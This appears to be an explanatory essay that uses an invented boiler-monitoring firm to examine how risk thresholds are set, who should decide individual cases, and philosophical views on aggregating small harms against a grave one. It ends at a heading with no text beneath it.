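# Human judgement and automated risk models in deciding whether a harm to one person is too great to risk

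## The decision, and the places where a person or a model can make it

Organisations often have to decide whether the chance of serious harm to one person is high enough to act on. Hospitals decide this about their patients, and ride-hailing companies decide it each time they match a driver with a passenger. In many such settings, a statistical model now estimates the chance, and the organisation acts when the estimate passes a set limit. People disagree about how high these limits should be and about whether the model or a person should make the final decision in a particular case, and these two disagreements are easy to confuse.

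Take an invented example. A firm monitors a million home gas boilers and can shut any one of them off remotely. Each evening its model estimates, for every boiler, the chance that carbon monoxide will poison the household tonight. A needless shut-off costs 500, in whatever currency: a cold night, an engineer's visit, some ill will. The firm enters a death at 5,000,000. To keep the sums short, suppose that every poisoning kills exactly one person and that a shut-off always prevents it. (Neither is true of real boilers.)

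Without a model, the firm can either leave every boiler on and accept whatever deaths follow, or shut them all off, at 500 million a night. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), a paper on medical prediction, recommends comparing any model with the equivalent defaults, treating no one and treating everyone, and a model is worth having only if it does better than both.

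### The terms

The *harm* in the example is the poisoning. Its *probability* is the chance that it happens tonight, and its *severity* is how bad it would be, which the firm has expressed as 5,000,000. The European Union (2026) defines "risk" in its consumer product law as the combination of probability and severity. Since the severity is the same for every boiler here, a boiler with a higher probability of poisoning has a higher risk.

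A *risk model* is a statistical or machine-learned procedure that turns facts about a case into an estimated probability of harm or a risk score. It may be a short formula or a large neural network. The *threshold* is the estimated risk at which the policy switches from one action to another, here from leaving the boiler on to shutting it off. Suppose the firm sets it at 1 in 10,000, the ratio of its two costs.

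Such a policy can go wrong through a *false alarm*, where the firm acts against a harm that would not have happened, or a *missed harm*, where it fails to act and the harm happens. Medical writers call these false positives and false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists both, along with the two correct results, as consequences to weigh when choosing a threshold. It also converts thresholds into odds. A doctor who treats at a 5% risk, for example, accepts up to 19 false positives for each true positive. The boiler firm, by the same conversion, accepts up to 9,999 needless shut-offs for each life it saves.

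The *base rate* is how often the harm occurs across all cases. For real boilers it is very low. The *Cross Government Report on Gas Safety and Carbon Monoxide (CO) Awareness* puts the number of UK households on the gas grid at over 23 million. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace and gas safety regulator, received reports of 92 carbon monoxide poisoning incidents from domestic gas in 2024/25, with one death and 133 non-fatal injuries (provisional figures). That is about four reported incidents a year per million homes, or very roughly one per 91 million household-nights. To find a boiler at the firm's threshold, the model therefore has to identify one that is about nine thousand times as dangerous as the average.

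The base rate also depends heavily on what one counts. The British figures come from mandatory reports of deaths and major injuries. In *Fatal Unintentional Non-Fire Related Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, Close, Iqbal and colleagues (2022) cite a study of one local authority area that found 4.64 carbon monoxide alarm incidents per 1,000 households in six months, equivalent to 4,640 per million. An alarm going off is much less serious than a major injury, but Close and colleagues add that possible chronic poisonings of this sort are hard to document and often go unnoticed.

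*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, explains that when a well-calibrated model predicts a 10 percent risk of death, about 10 percent of such patients die. A model can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If the boiler model ranked all million boilers perfectly but gave each one ten times its true risk, the firm would start shutting off boilers whose real risk was 1 in 100,000.

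### Three decisions in one line of a log

One line of the firm's log might read "boiler 48,213, estimated risk 1 in 8,000, limit 1 in 10,000, shut off." That line contains three decisions. Somebody decided how much risk to one person is acceptable, somebody or the model decided how large the risk from this boiler is, and a person or an automated system decided to shut it off tonight.

People can agree on a patient's estimated risk but disagree on the limit above which to treat it. Guidelines often recommend tamoxifen, a drug for preventing breast cancer, to patients whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, but *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports no consensus on what that threshold should be. Some put it at 1.66% and others at 2%, so a woman with an estimated risk of 1.8% gets the recommendation under the first threshold but not the second.

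The right action can depend on more than the estimate of poisoning. On a night of hard frost, with a newborn in the house, the loss from a shut-off is well above 500, and the firm might do better to phone the household or send an engineer. The estimate does not include the weather, though a program could also take it into account when choosing what to do. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes a 2018 study of bail decisions that described the process as data, then prediction, then decision. According to that study, researchers run a "bake-off" for the most accurate prediction, but the step from prediction to decision matters at least as much.

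American regulators have worked with a version of this distinction for decades. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report mainly about chemicals that may cause cancer, called the use of facts to estimate health effects *risk assessment* and the choice among possible responses *risk management*. Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* says that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", for instance about whether a risk is acceptable.

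When data are missing, scientists estimating a risk have to choose among several plausible ways to fill the gap, and the National Research Council committee treated some of those choices as policy choices. The boiler firm would face the same problem whenever a sensor stopped reporting. If its engineers have the model assume the worst, the estimate jumps in every home where the sensor's battery is flat. The committee wanted agencies to keep the estimate and the decision distinct in writing, but it advised against splitting the work between separate organisations, because the people doing the two jobs need to talk to each other.

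However much the firm automates, people set the limit. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) describes why regulators find a fixed limit attractive. They resolve the value question once, when they set the standard, and technical staff can then check compliance mechanically, with no ethical decision in each case. People still make the ethical decision, but they make it earlier and are probably more senior. Fischhoff also quotes a survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency that found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. European Union law counts a product as safe if it presents no risk, or only minimum risks "considered acceptable", so someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (European Commission, 2024) covers a separate matter, the criteria for assessing how large the risk is.

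A system that learns from data still depends on choices people make. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation. Programmers can translate an existing written rule into software, including its limit. They can train a model to copy past staff decisions, which carries over the limit those staff applied, even if nobody wrote it down. Or they can train a model to predict an outcome, which somebody has to choose. A bad choice of outcome can do as much damage as a badly set limit. The chapter describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to pick patients for extra care. The developers had it predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit.

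If the firm left the limit to statistics, it would be doing something that *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rejects in medicine. The guide says that the threshold should rest on medical arguments, and that searching for the value that maximises some statistical index is "inconsistent with decision theory". Leaving a software default in place is also a choice. A common default is one half, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* considers well motivated if the two kinds of error are equally bad and the model is correctly specified. At the boiler firm, a threshold of one half would leave a family asleep beside a boiler with a 49% chance of killing one of them. If a program computes the limit from the two costs, whoever typed in the 5,000,000 has set it.

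### Four arrangements

What the firm can hand over is the estimate, the action, or both. There are four basic ways to divide them.

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who decides about this boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model | The model: the valve closes when the estimate passes the threshold |
| Model with deferral | The model, and a person for the cases it hands over | The model in most cases, a person in the rest |
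| Person advised by the model | A person who can see the model's estimate | The person, every time |
| Person alone | A person with no model | The person, every time |

*Deferral* is a rule by which the system sends a case to a person instead of deciding it. For example, the firm might have the model send a person every boiler whose estimate is close to the threshold. The person who receives these cases is the *reviewer*. Someone who gets a recommendation from the model and may depart from it is also a reviewer, and a decision to depart from it is an *override*.

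Deferral and advice differ in which cases a person reviews, though they look alike to the reviewer, who sees a number on a screen in both. Under deferral, no one reviews a boiler that the model confidently scores as safe, so if the model is wrong, no one has a chance to catch the mistake. Under advice, a person reviews every case, including the routine ones.

Checking a million boilers every night, many of them unremarkable, would take about 16,700 hours at one minute each, or some 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A firm that wanted people to decide everything would in practice need something to shorten the list, such as a phone call from a worried customer or an alarm in the kitchen, and whatever shortened the list would partly determine the decision. An engineer working without a model also has a limit on the risk she will accept, even if she has never put a number on it, and a colleague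 on the same shift may have a different one.

### Why a single grave case is hard

A false alarm is easier to undo than a missed harm. A household left without heating overnight can have it back in the morning, and the firm can compensate it. Carbon monoxide cuts off the body's oxygen supply, which can cause permanent neurological damage or death, as Close and colleagues explain. The firm cannot compensate a customer who has died. Fischhoff reproduces the Environmental Protection Agency's list of considerations for judging whether a risk is acceptable, which includes reversibility and whether people took the risk on voluntarily.

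The harm also falls on one household, while thousands share the cost of avoiding it. Adding everything up gives one total for all customers, and Fischhoff points out that such totals can look good while a few people do very badly. Those few may not be spread evenly across the population. In England, Close and colleagues found that 51% of fatal unintentional carbon monoxide poisonings (from all sources, excluding fires) occurred among the most deprived two-fifths of the population, and they suggest that poorer housing and poorly maintained heating appliances are the likely reason.

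Such deaths are also rare. Close and colleagues collected 750 in England and Wales over 22 years. Their percentages imply that a central heating boiler was the known source in about 70, though more than a third of the records don't give a source. The British reports for the five years to 2024/25 contain nine carbon monoxide deaths from domestic gas. At that rate, a firm with a million boilers would see one about every thirteen years. A reviewer could work there for half a career without seeing a case, and so would have little to learn from.

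The model also has too few cases. Its estimate for boiler 48,213 is based on boilers with similar recorded features, much as a car insurer in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* prices a skilled driver by the accidents of other people with red sports cars. For very small risks, even the comparison group provides too little data. The National Academies chapter describes the largest animal study then on record, which used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate risks that small, they had to extend a curve beyond the data, and several curves that fitted the experiments about equally well gave very different answers at low doses.

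Checking the boiler model has the same problem. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 boilers a 1 in 10,000 risk of poisoning someone that night, and is perfectly calibrated. The expected number of poisonings is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, so a night without poisonings is little evidence of whether the estimates were right. The firm cannot count the poisonings that boilers above the threshold would have caused, because it has shut those boilers off. If an engineer inspects one the next morning and finds a blocked flue, the firm learns that the boiler was faulty, but not whether anyone would have died.

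## Whether a harm to one person can be too grave to risk, whatever others gain

The boiler firm counts a death as 5,000,000 and a needless shut-off as 500, so it treats 10,000 cold nights as equal to one death. Suppose it learns that a boiler will certainly kill a man tonight unless the firm cuts off the gas to his whole district of 20,000 homes. By the firm's figures, it should leave the gas on, because the cold nights add up to 10 million, twice the figure for the death. Many people think this must be wrong, and that it would still be wrong with 20 million homes. If they are right, the firm can't justify its limit of 1 in 10,000 just by dividing one figure by the other.

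### One life against any number of headaches

Philosophers usually discuss the problem using a smaller harm than a night without heating. In Life for Headaches, a case in Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, someone can either save one person's life or spare a multitude of people a minor headache each. Lazar thinks one ought to save the life, however large the multitude.

Someone who reasons by *expected value* disagrees. They multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability, add up the results for everyone affected, and pick the option with the best total. When the outcomes are certain, they simply add up the gains and losses, so enough headaches will outweigh a life. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* draws the same consequence from the utilitarian approach to helping others, on which small benefits to enough people can always outweigh one person's survival, even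 if the benefit is only seeing the climax of the World Cup final.

*Absolute prohibitions*, at the other extreme, rule out certain acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Elizabeth Anscombe's view that nobody may ever punish someone they know to be innocent. He treats such prohibitions as one form of *strict priority* (he calls it lexical priority), where one kind of reason always comes before another, however much of the other is at stake. Alphabetical order works the same way, because the second letters of two words only matter when the first letters are the same.

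*Limited aggregation* is an intermediate view, on which many smaller harms can together outweigh a grave one only if each is serious enough to compare with it. According to Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, the view attracts people who would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but would let that person die to save a large enough number of people's arms.

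The view needs a test for which harms are serious enough to count, and Lazar takes one from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A harm is *irrelevant*, and doesn't count against a graver one, if the person facing it would have a duty to bear it when she could either avoid it or save someone else from the graver harm. Anyone should put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches are irrelevant to a death, and no number of them can outweigh it. Lazar thinks nobody has a duty to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, so losing both legs does count against a death, and enough such losses outweigh it.

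The argument for limited aggregation is that nobody suffers the combined pain of many headaches, whereas one person suffers the whole loss of a death. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, explains that if we fail to prevent the headaches, many people will have a headache, but nobody will suffer anything worse. Philosophers call this respecting the separateness of persons. One could go further and never add up harms at all, but Francis points out that one would then have to save one person from two broken legs rather than a million people from one broken leg each.

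Limited aggregation has odd results even without risk. Suppose a rescuer can save either some people's legs or the fingers of so many more people that she should save the fingers. She then learns that she could save one person's life instead. Fingers are irrelevant next to a life, but legs aren't, and there are enough legs to outweigh the life. On the standard versions of the view, she should now save the legs, so an option she doesn't take has changed which of the other two she should choose. Lazar reports John Halstead's point that she ought to pay to find out whether a life is at stake, even though she knows she wouldn't save it. Lazar's own version avoids this result but has a similar reversal in another case, which he defends.

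### When the death is only a chance

The boiler firm only ever has estimates of the chance that a particular boiler will kill someone, and nearly all of them are tiny. Suppose that tonight each of the firm's million homes faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of one death (far above the real British rate), and that the risks are independent. Every estimate is under the firm's threshold, so the firm leaves every boiler on. The expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

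On the *ex ante view*, we judge a risky act by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. No household in the example faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death, so each has only a weak claim to a shut-off. These claims are too weak to make a cold night irrelevant, so the firm may leave the boilers on.

On the *ex post view*, we judge the act by the harms people would actually suffer in each possible outcome. About ten people will die, and each will lose as much as the man in the condemned district. Since no number of cold nights could outweigh his death, none can outweigh theirs, so the firm should shut off all one million boilers.

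Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, uses a mining accident to show why people find the ex post view attractive. One miner out of a large group is trapped, nobody knows which, and a rescue is sure to succeed. Each miner is very unlikely to be the one underground, but it seems absurd to treat the rescue as less urgent for that reason, since it will save a life whichever miner is trapped.

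The ex post view is harder to state as a usable rule. Steuwer considers a version that depends on what will in fact happen, so it cannot guide a decision made beforehand. Another version gives a claim to whoever turns out worst off, discounted by the chance that nobody is harmed. This fails when the harms occur together. If a faulty software update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in every one of the million homes at once, the expected number of deaths is still ten, but the chance that anyone dies is only 1 in 100,000. The discounted claim is therefore tiny, and would be just as tiny with a billion homes. Steuwer then tries counting everyone's claims in each possible outcome, but argues that neither way of comparing them is plausible. He concludes that this difficulty strengthens the case for the ex ante view.

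A different objection to the ex post view comes from a vaccination case that Francis takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. A programme would protect a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, but each child would have an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine. Before the injections, vaccination is in every child's interest, but about a hundred children will die, so the ex post view seems to forbid the programme. Francis finds the objection persuasive but not decisive, because vaccination will turn out not to have been in the interest of the children who die.

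### Francis's objections to both views

Francis argues against the ex ante view with a case in which we can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or eight hundred people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. On the ex ante view, these small risks are irrelevant next to certain death, so we should save Ted and let eight hundred people die, which Francis thinks is plainly false.

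His objection to the ex post view also uses lotteries. Ninety-nine million people each hold one ticket out of a hundred million, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or save ninety-nine million other people from a broken finger. There is a 99% chance that somebody dies, so on the ex post view we must stop the lottery, just as we would have to if Ted held all ninety-nine million tickets himself.

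Now suppose that only Bill has to take part, with one ticket. His risk is one in a hundred million, and surely we may save the fingers, just as people may drive to hospital with a broken finger even though driving puts pedestrians at some small risk of death. So Bill's claim alone is too weak to make the fingers irrelevant. His ticket and his risk stay the same in the full lottery, and everyone else's risk is the same as his. If the fingers now become irrelevant, it can only be because we have added up ninety-nine million weak claims into one strong claim that nobody holds. People turned to limited aggregation to avoid that kind of adding.

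Francis solves this by distinguishing two senses in which a claim can be strong. A claim against a small risk of death is strong in that it still counts when someone else faces certain death, because the possible harm is death. But it is weak in that it can't stop lesser harms from counting, because the death is so unlikely. On this view, eight hundred New Yorkers outweigh Ted, and ninety-nine million broken fingers outweigh the lottery.

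A drawback of this view is that small harms can outweigh a certain death if nobody knows whose it will be. Francis accepts this and defends it with the example of in-flight entertainment. Making the screens causes air pollution, which he estimates kills between 100 and 330 people a year if it is proportional to the industry's share of the world economy. He warns that the real figure could be quite different. Hardly anyone thinks it obvious that airlines must give up films. But he thinks the case for stopping would be much more plausible if making the screens leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. As he says himself, this shows a difference in people's intuitions about the two cases, so someone who thinks that difference is a mistake will learn little from the example.

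Another question is how to describe the person at risk, which philosophers call the problem of designation. In Francis's example, a virus will kill Superman, who is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. This can be described as certain death for one person or as a 50% risk of death for each of two men. The boiler firm can likewise describe a household as "the residents at boiler 48,213", with a small risk, or as "whoever has the blocked flue", with a large one. Francis's answer is to use each person's own assessment of the risk, but only where the decision-maker and the people at risk have the same information. It doesn't cover the firm, which has an estimate that the household has never seen.

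### Three judgements that seem to conflict

Lazar starts from three judgements that many people share:

1. Saving a life is more important than averting any number of headaches.
2. In a single choice, if the risk of death is low enough and the headaches are numerous enough, one should avert the headaches.
3. It is still permissible to go on making choices of that kind, even though we know that in the long run some of the small risks will end in a death.

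After enough repetitions, people have died so that others could avoid headaches, which the first judgement seems to forbid. But Lazar says that giving up the third judgement would mean health insurers could not pay to treat minor ailments if the money could save even one life, and nobody could drive to the shop for popcorn.

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes the same objection to contractualist views in general. Contractualists hold, roughly, that a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects, and many of them refuse to add up harms across people. Fried argues that many of their principles in effect add up harms anyway, and that the rest work only for a few unusual cases. She writes that, if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk, these principles "would rule out all action".

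Lazar lists the possible reply that the interests on both sides are often weightier than the examples suggest. This has some force for the boilers, though it doesn't work for popcorn. If the firm left a million homes unheated through a winter night, some frail people would probably die of cold, so there would be deaths to weigh on both sides.

His own answer combines the two views of risk. He compares each person's prospects (ex ante) with the harms others would actually suffer (ex post), and asks how much risk a person would have to accept to prevent those harms. If she would have to accept the risk she faces, she has no claim to protection from it.

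Suppose Xavier faces a 90% risk of death and many others face a 90% risk of a headache. Anyone should accept a headache to spare him that risk, so the headaches are irrelevant, and no number of them outweighs Xavier's claim. If Xavier's risk is 1 in 10,000, nobody has to accept a headache to spare him, so the headaches count. Lazar thinks Xavier would have to bear that risk to prevent nine million headaches, so Xavier has no claim and we should prevent the headaches.

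Then repeat the second choice 9,000 times, with a different person in Xavier's place each time. The expected number of deaths is now 0.9. The people with headaches lose their claims, because each of them should put up with a headache to prevent that. But nobody in Xavier's position has regained a claim, since each still faces only 1 in 10,000. When no one on either side has a claim, Lazar lets us add everything up, and with enough headaches we may go on averting them. (He needed a further rule, which fills out his final version, to stop one person's claim against a 50% risk of death from outweighing ten expected deaths spread over millions.)

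The table applies these views to the boiler firm, using the firm's prices and the assumption that a cold night is too minor to count against a death.

| View | One known man will certainly die, or a million homes go cold | A million homes each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of a death, or all go cold | Save the one known man, or remove the million small risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Keep the homes warm | Leave the boilers on | Remove the small risks |
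| Strict priority for safety | Save the man | Shut them all off | Remove the small risks |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Save the man | Leave the boilers on | Save the man |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Save the man | Shut them all off | Remove the small risks |
| Lazar's combined view | Save the man | Leave the boilers on | Remove the small risks |
| Francis's view | Save the man | Leave the boilers on | Remove the small risks |

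Lazar and Francis depart from expected-value reasoning only in the first case, where a known person faces a very high risk. They would protect someone like the man in the district. Fried therefore has a point about ordinary small risks, where both of them add up expected harms and benefits across people. Lazar asks how much risk one person would have to bear for the others, but gives no number for how high that risk must be before the protection starts.

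### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a related difficulty for absolute prohibitions, with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save a group is to shoot the skier above it. A marksman believes he ought to kill a guilty attacker to defend others, but must never kill an innocent person who happens to be a threat. He doesn't know whether either skier realises what is about to happen.

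Suppose he may shoot a skier when he is at least 95% confident that the skier is guilty. He is 96% confident about each skier, and the two probabilities are independent, so he may shoot either one considered alone. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance that at least one is innocent. That is more than the 5% he allows, so it seems he may not shoot both.

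Huemer argues that people who believe in an absolute prohibition have difficulty saying what happens when an act only might violate it. If any chance of a violation is enough to forbid an act, nearly everything is forbidden. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. If the limit is somewhere in between, two acts can each be permissible whether or not the other is done, yet doing both can be wrong because their combined risk exceeds the limit. Huemer finds that hard to believe, and it violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

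Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against the view that the second shot is wrong because the first has used up part of the permitted risk. Suppose a court may run at most a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and a very cautious country convicts only when the chance of innocence is under a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. With a million convictions just under that limit, it would still punish about fifty innocent people on average, and the risk of punishing at least one would be practically 100%. If earlier risks reduce the risk allowed later, no large country may have criminal courts. It also becomes unclear whose earlier decisions count. A juror who had once convicted someone on slightly weak evidence would need stronger evidence in her next trial than the juror sitting beside her.

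### Limits that protect each person separately

A better reply is that the duty not to kill the innocent is owed to each person separately. Each skier can object to the 4% chance that the marksman is wrong about him, but not to the 7.84% chance that the marksman is wrong about at least one of them, because neither skier bears that combined risk. On this reply, the marksman may shoot both. He applies an *individual cap*, a limit on the risk any one person may bear, whatever others would gain. The same reasoning allows criminal courts, as long as no particular defendant faces too high a chance of wrongful punishment.

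Huemer agrees that this version is an improvement, but he points out that the paradox returns when both risks fall on the same person. This happens with a boiler, which puts the same household at risk every night. If the firm treats its 1 in 10,000 as an individual cap, a household whose boiler stays just under the cap every night for a year faces a total risk of about 3.6%, though no single night breaks the rule. An individual cap therefore means little without a stated period.

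His stronger objection is that a cap on each person's risk ignores how many people are harmed. A soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A 10% cap forbids only the shooting, because the other two options each put a person's risk of being wrongfully killed at exactly 10%. An individual cap can therefore allow a million certain deaths while forbidding a roughly one-in-ten chance of one wrongful death, so anyone who uses a cap also needs some way of counting the total.

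Tarsney defends limits on risk in another way, starting with why a limit should be at one level rather than another. He imagines someone who would rather watch a match this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. In this example, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If there was no promise, painting is worth 5 and the match is worth 20. Let *p* be the probability that he promised. Painting has a value of at least 20 with probability *p*, because then it keeps a promise, and the match does with probability 1 − *p*. Once *p* reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Economists call this *stochastic dominance*, and choosing the dominated option is very hard to justify.

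That gives a principled limit of 50%, but Tarsney concedes that it is implausibly lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. He treats it as a minimum and allows for stricter rules on other grounds.

Tarsney denies that the combined risk to the skiers matters. Someone who believes in such prohibitions won't tell one lie now, even to avoid telling five later, so she doesn't trade off one occasion against another. Tarsney concludes that she should judge each choice separately, and that a combination of permissible choices is permissible. In a further version from Smith and Jackson, the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices, as long as he could have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice with a 7.84% risk, and he may not fire. So whether he may kill both with one bullet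 depends on whether he could also have killed them one at a time. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive but accepts it as a drawback of his view.

### Ranking safety strictly first

If the firm literally always put safety before comfort, it would face three problems that Lee-Stronach (2018) discusses for such moral priorities in *Morality Under Risk*. He calls them the permissiveness problem, the low risk problem and the agglomeration problem.

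A rule that counts comfort only when two options are equally safe runs into trouble with low risks. It would require the firm to shut off a boiler with a one-in-a-billion risk, because off is slightly safer than on. Exact ties hardly ever occur, so comfort would almost never count. If cold is also dangerous, the firm would have to compare two tiny risks and choose the option with the lower estimate, even when the difference is only noise in the model.

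The firm could avoid this by applying the priority only when a death is certain, but that would be far too permissive, since no estimate ever reaches certainty. Treating death as infinitely bad doesn't help either. Tarsney notes that an act with any chance of an infinitely bad result has the same expected value as an act certain to produce it. Expected value would therefore give the firm no more reason to shut off a boiler sure to kill than one with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing.

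It could also apply the priority above some limit, and then it has the skiers' problem of agglomeration, or combined risks.

Lee-Stronach nevertheless argues that almost every absolutist theory can give plausible verdicts about risk. He uses expected-value theory but allows exceptions to some of its axioms. One of these axioms, Continuity, implies that if comfort is better than discomfort and discomfort is better than death, then some small enough risk of death is worth taking for the comfort. Someone who ranks safety strictly first denies this. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) go further and argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory.

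Lazar's paper on limited aggregation shows that the obvious approach, which is to ignore trivial harms whenever a life is actually at stake and then compare expected values, can still let headaches outweigh a probable death. Suppose saving Xavier is worth 1,000,000 and preventing a headache is worth 1, or 0 if a life is actually at stake. Xavier has a 99% chance of being fatally ill, and a billion people have a 10% chance of getting a headache (all of them or none). Treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000. (Lazar's table has 999,000, apparently a slip.) Treating the others has value only if Xavier is healthy and they are ill. The probability of that is 0.1%, but with a billion headaches the expected value is 1,000,000. The approach therefore favours preventing the headaches, even though Xavier's life is almost certainly at stake.

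A possible repair, which Lazar mentions but doesn't develop, is to put a ceiling on values. Suppose that any number of headaches together count for at most half as much as a life. A 90% risk of death then outweighs all of them, and a 1 in 10,000 risk doesn't outweigh a large number, which fits the first two of Lazar's judgements but not the third. After 10,000 choices at the lower risk, there is one expected death, but all the headaches together still count for at most half a life. The firm could approve every choice in the series and then have to reject the series as a whole.

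### Setting a rule for a million boilers

An engineer who leaves one boiler on when the risk of a death is 1 in 100,000 can reasonably expect that nobody will die, but a firm that makes the same choice a million times by entering one number in a program can be almost sure that at least one person will die.

Expected-value reasoning gives the same answer for one boiler as for a million. Leaving one boiler on costs 50 in expected deaths, and shutting it off costs 500. For a million boilers the figures are 50 million and 500 million, so the ratio is the same. But scale affects the firm's other options. Spending ten million to design a safer valve would be absurd for one boiler, but across a million it might pay for itself within a night.

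A defender of the ex post view has more trouble. Lazar suggests that she might allow a series of acts when each is permissible by itself, but forbid a single act that carries the same total risk for the same small benefits. He thinks this is an option but doubts that it will work. The boiler firm's policy shows one reason for doubt, because it fits both descriptions. The firm enters a single number, and it also closes, or doesn't close, a million separate valves. Tarsney would probably count a million choices, since he counts choices by what a person can control independently. If the firm had only a master valve for the whole network, it would have one choice. The households and their risks would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that what the firm owes them depends on how many valves it can control.

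A policy-setter may have a better justification than someone deciding a single case. Over the years, each household gets the heating and bears the risk, much as each child in the vaccination case gets both the protection and the danger. Francis notes that even people who refuse to add up harms might support a government policy of saving the greater expected number, because it is in everyone's interest beforehand. This justification is strongest when the risks are roughly equal. In England, the poorest areas have more than their share of carbon monoxide deaths, and a household with an old boiler and a landlord who won't service it bears more risk under the same rule. The justification fails for people who bear the risk without benefiting, such as the pedestrians in the driving examples.

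As the firm's model improves, the risks will look less equal. Suppose the average risk of 1 in 100,000 comes almost entirely from twenty boilers, each with a 50% chance of killing someone tonight, so that there are still ten expected deaths. On both the ex ante view and Lazar's, no household had a strong claim before the firm knew this. Now twenty households do, and no number of cold nights elsewhere could outweigh their claims. Lazar says that advances in artificial intelligence have made formal moral theories for risky decisions more urgent, and a program that followed either view would have to act differently as its estimates improved.

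Lazar's account can answer the objection that this rewards a firm for not looking. He ties both duties of rescue and claims to aid to the evidence a person has, or would have if she were appropriately diligent. If the firm could have found the twenty boilers with reasonable checking, those households had a strong claim all along.

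## Turning the limit into a number that a machine can apply

### The break-even threshold

The boiler firm got its limit of 1 in 10,000 by dividing 500 by 5,000,000. That division is a shortcut to a *break-even threshold*, the point where the expected cost of acting equals the expected cost of not acting.

Let *p* be the probability that a boiler will kill someone tonight, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a missed harm. If the firm shuts the boiler off, it wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it leaves the boiler on, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. The two are equal when *p* × *L* = (1 − *p*) × *C*, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

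*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Shutting the boiler off is cheaper on average than leaving it on only when the probability is above *p\**. With the firm's figures, *p\** is 500 / 5,000,500, or 1 in 10,001.

The stray 1 is there because the formula ignores the cost of a correct shut-off. The household still goes cold, so a missed death costs only 4,999,500 more than a correct shut-off. With that figure as *L*, the threshold is exactly 1 in 10,000. The correction hardly matters here, but it does when the remedy is nearly as bad as the harm. If a remedy costs 500 and the harm costs 1,000, the threshold is one third without the correction and one half with it.

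Suppose the resident is frail, and the firm puts the cost of a needless shut-off in her home at 20,000. The threshold becomes 20,000 / 5,020,000, or 1 in 251, about forty times as high as before. If her boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her tonight, the firm should leave it on, though it should shut off the same boiler in the home of a neighbour who isn't frail.

The formula accepts more risk from the boiler for a frail person because the cold is dangerous to her as well. If the 20,000 covers only her risk of dying from cold, then at 5,000,000 a death it represents a risk of 1 in 250. Under the formula, the firm would then shut off the boiler only if it is more dangerous than the cold. The price of a death no longer matters, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. But the firm has to know that she is frail, because a program with no record of her health will apply the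 limit of 1 in 10,000.

The formula assumes that the model is well calibrated and that the firm has only two options, so it needs extending if someone can phone the household first. It also assumes that a shut-off always works. If shut-offs prevent only half the deaths because some households light a charcoal barbecue indoors to keep warm, the threshold doubles to about 1 in 5,000.

The cost of one shut-off must also not depend on how many other boilers the firm shuts off. If it shuts off 5,000 in one night, its engineers may need a week to reach them all, and each shut-off will cost more than 500. Finally, the formula adds up costs across people, and someone who rejects that for the reasons in the previous section will want a cap as well.

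### Putting a price on a death

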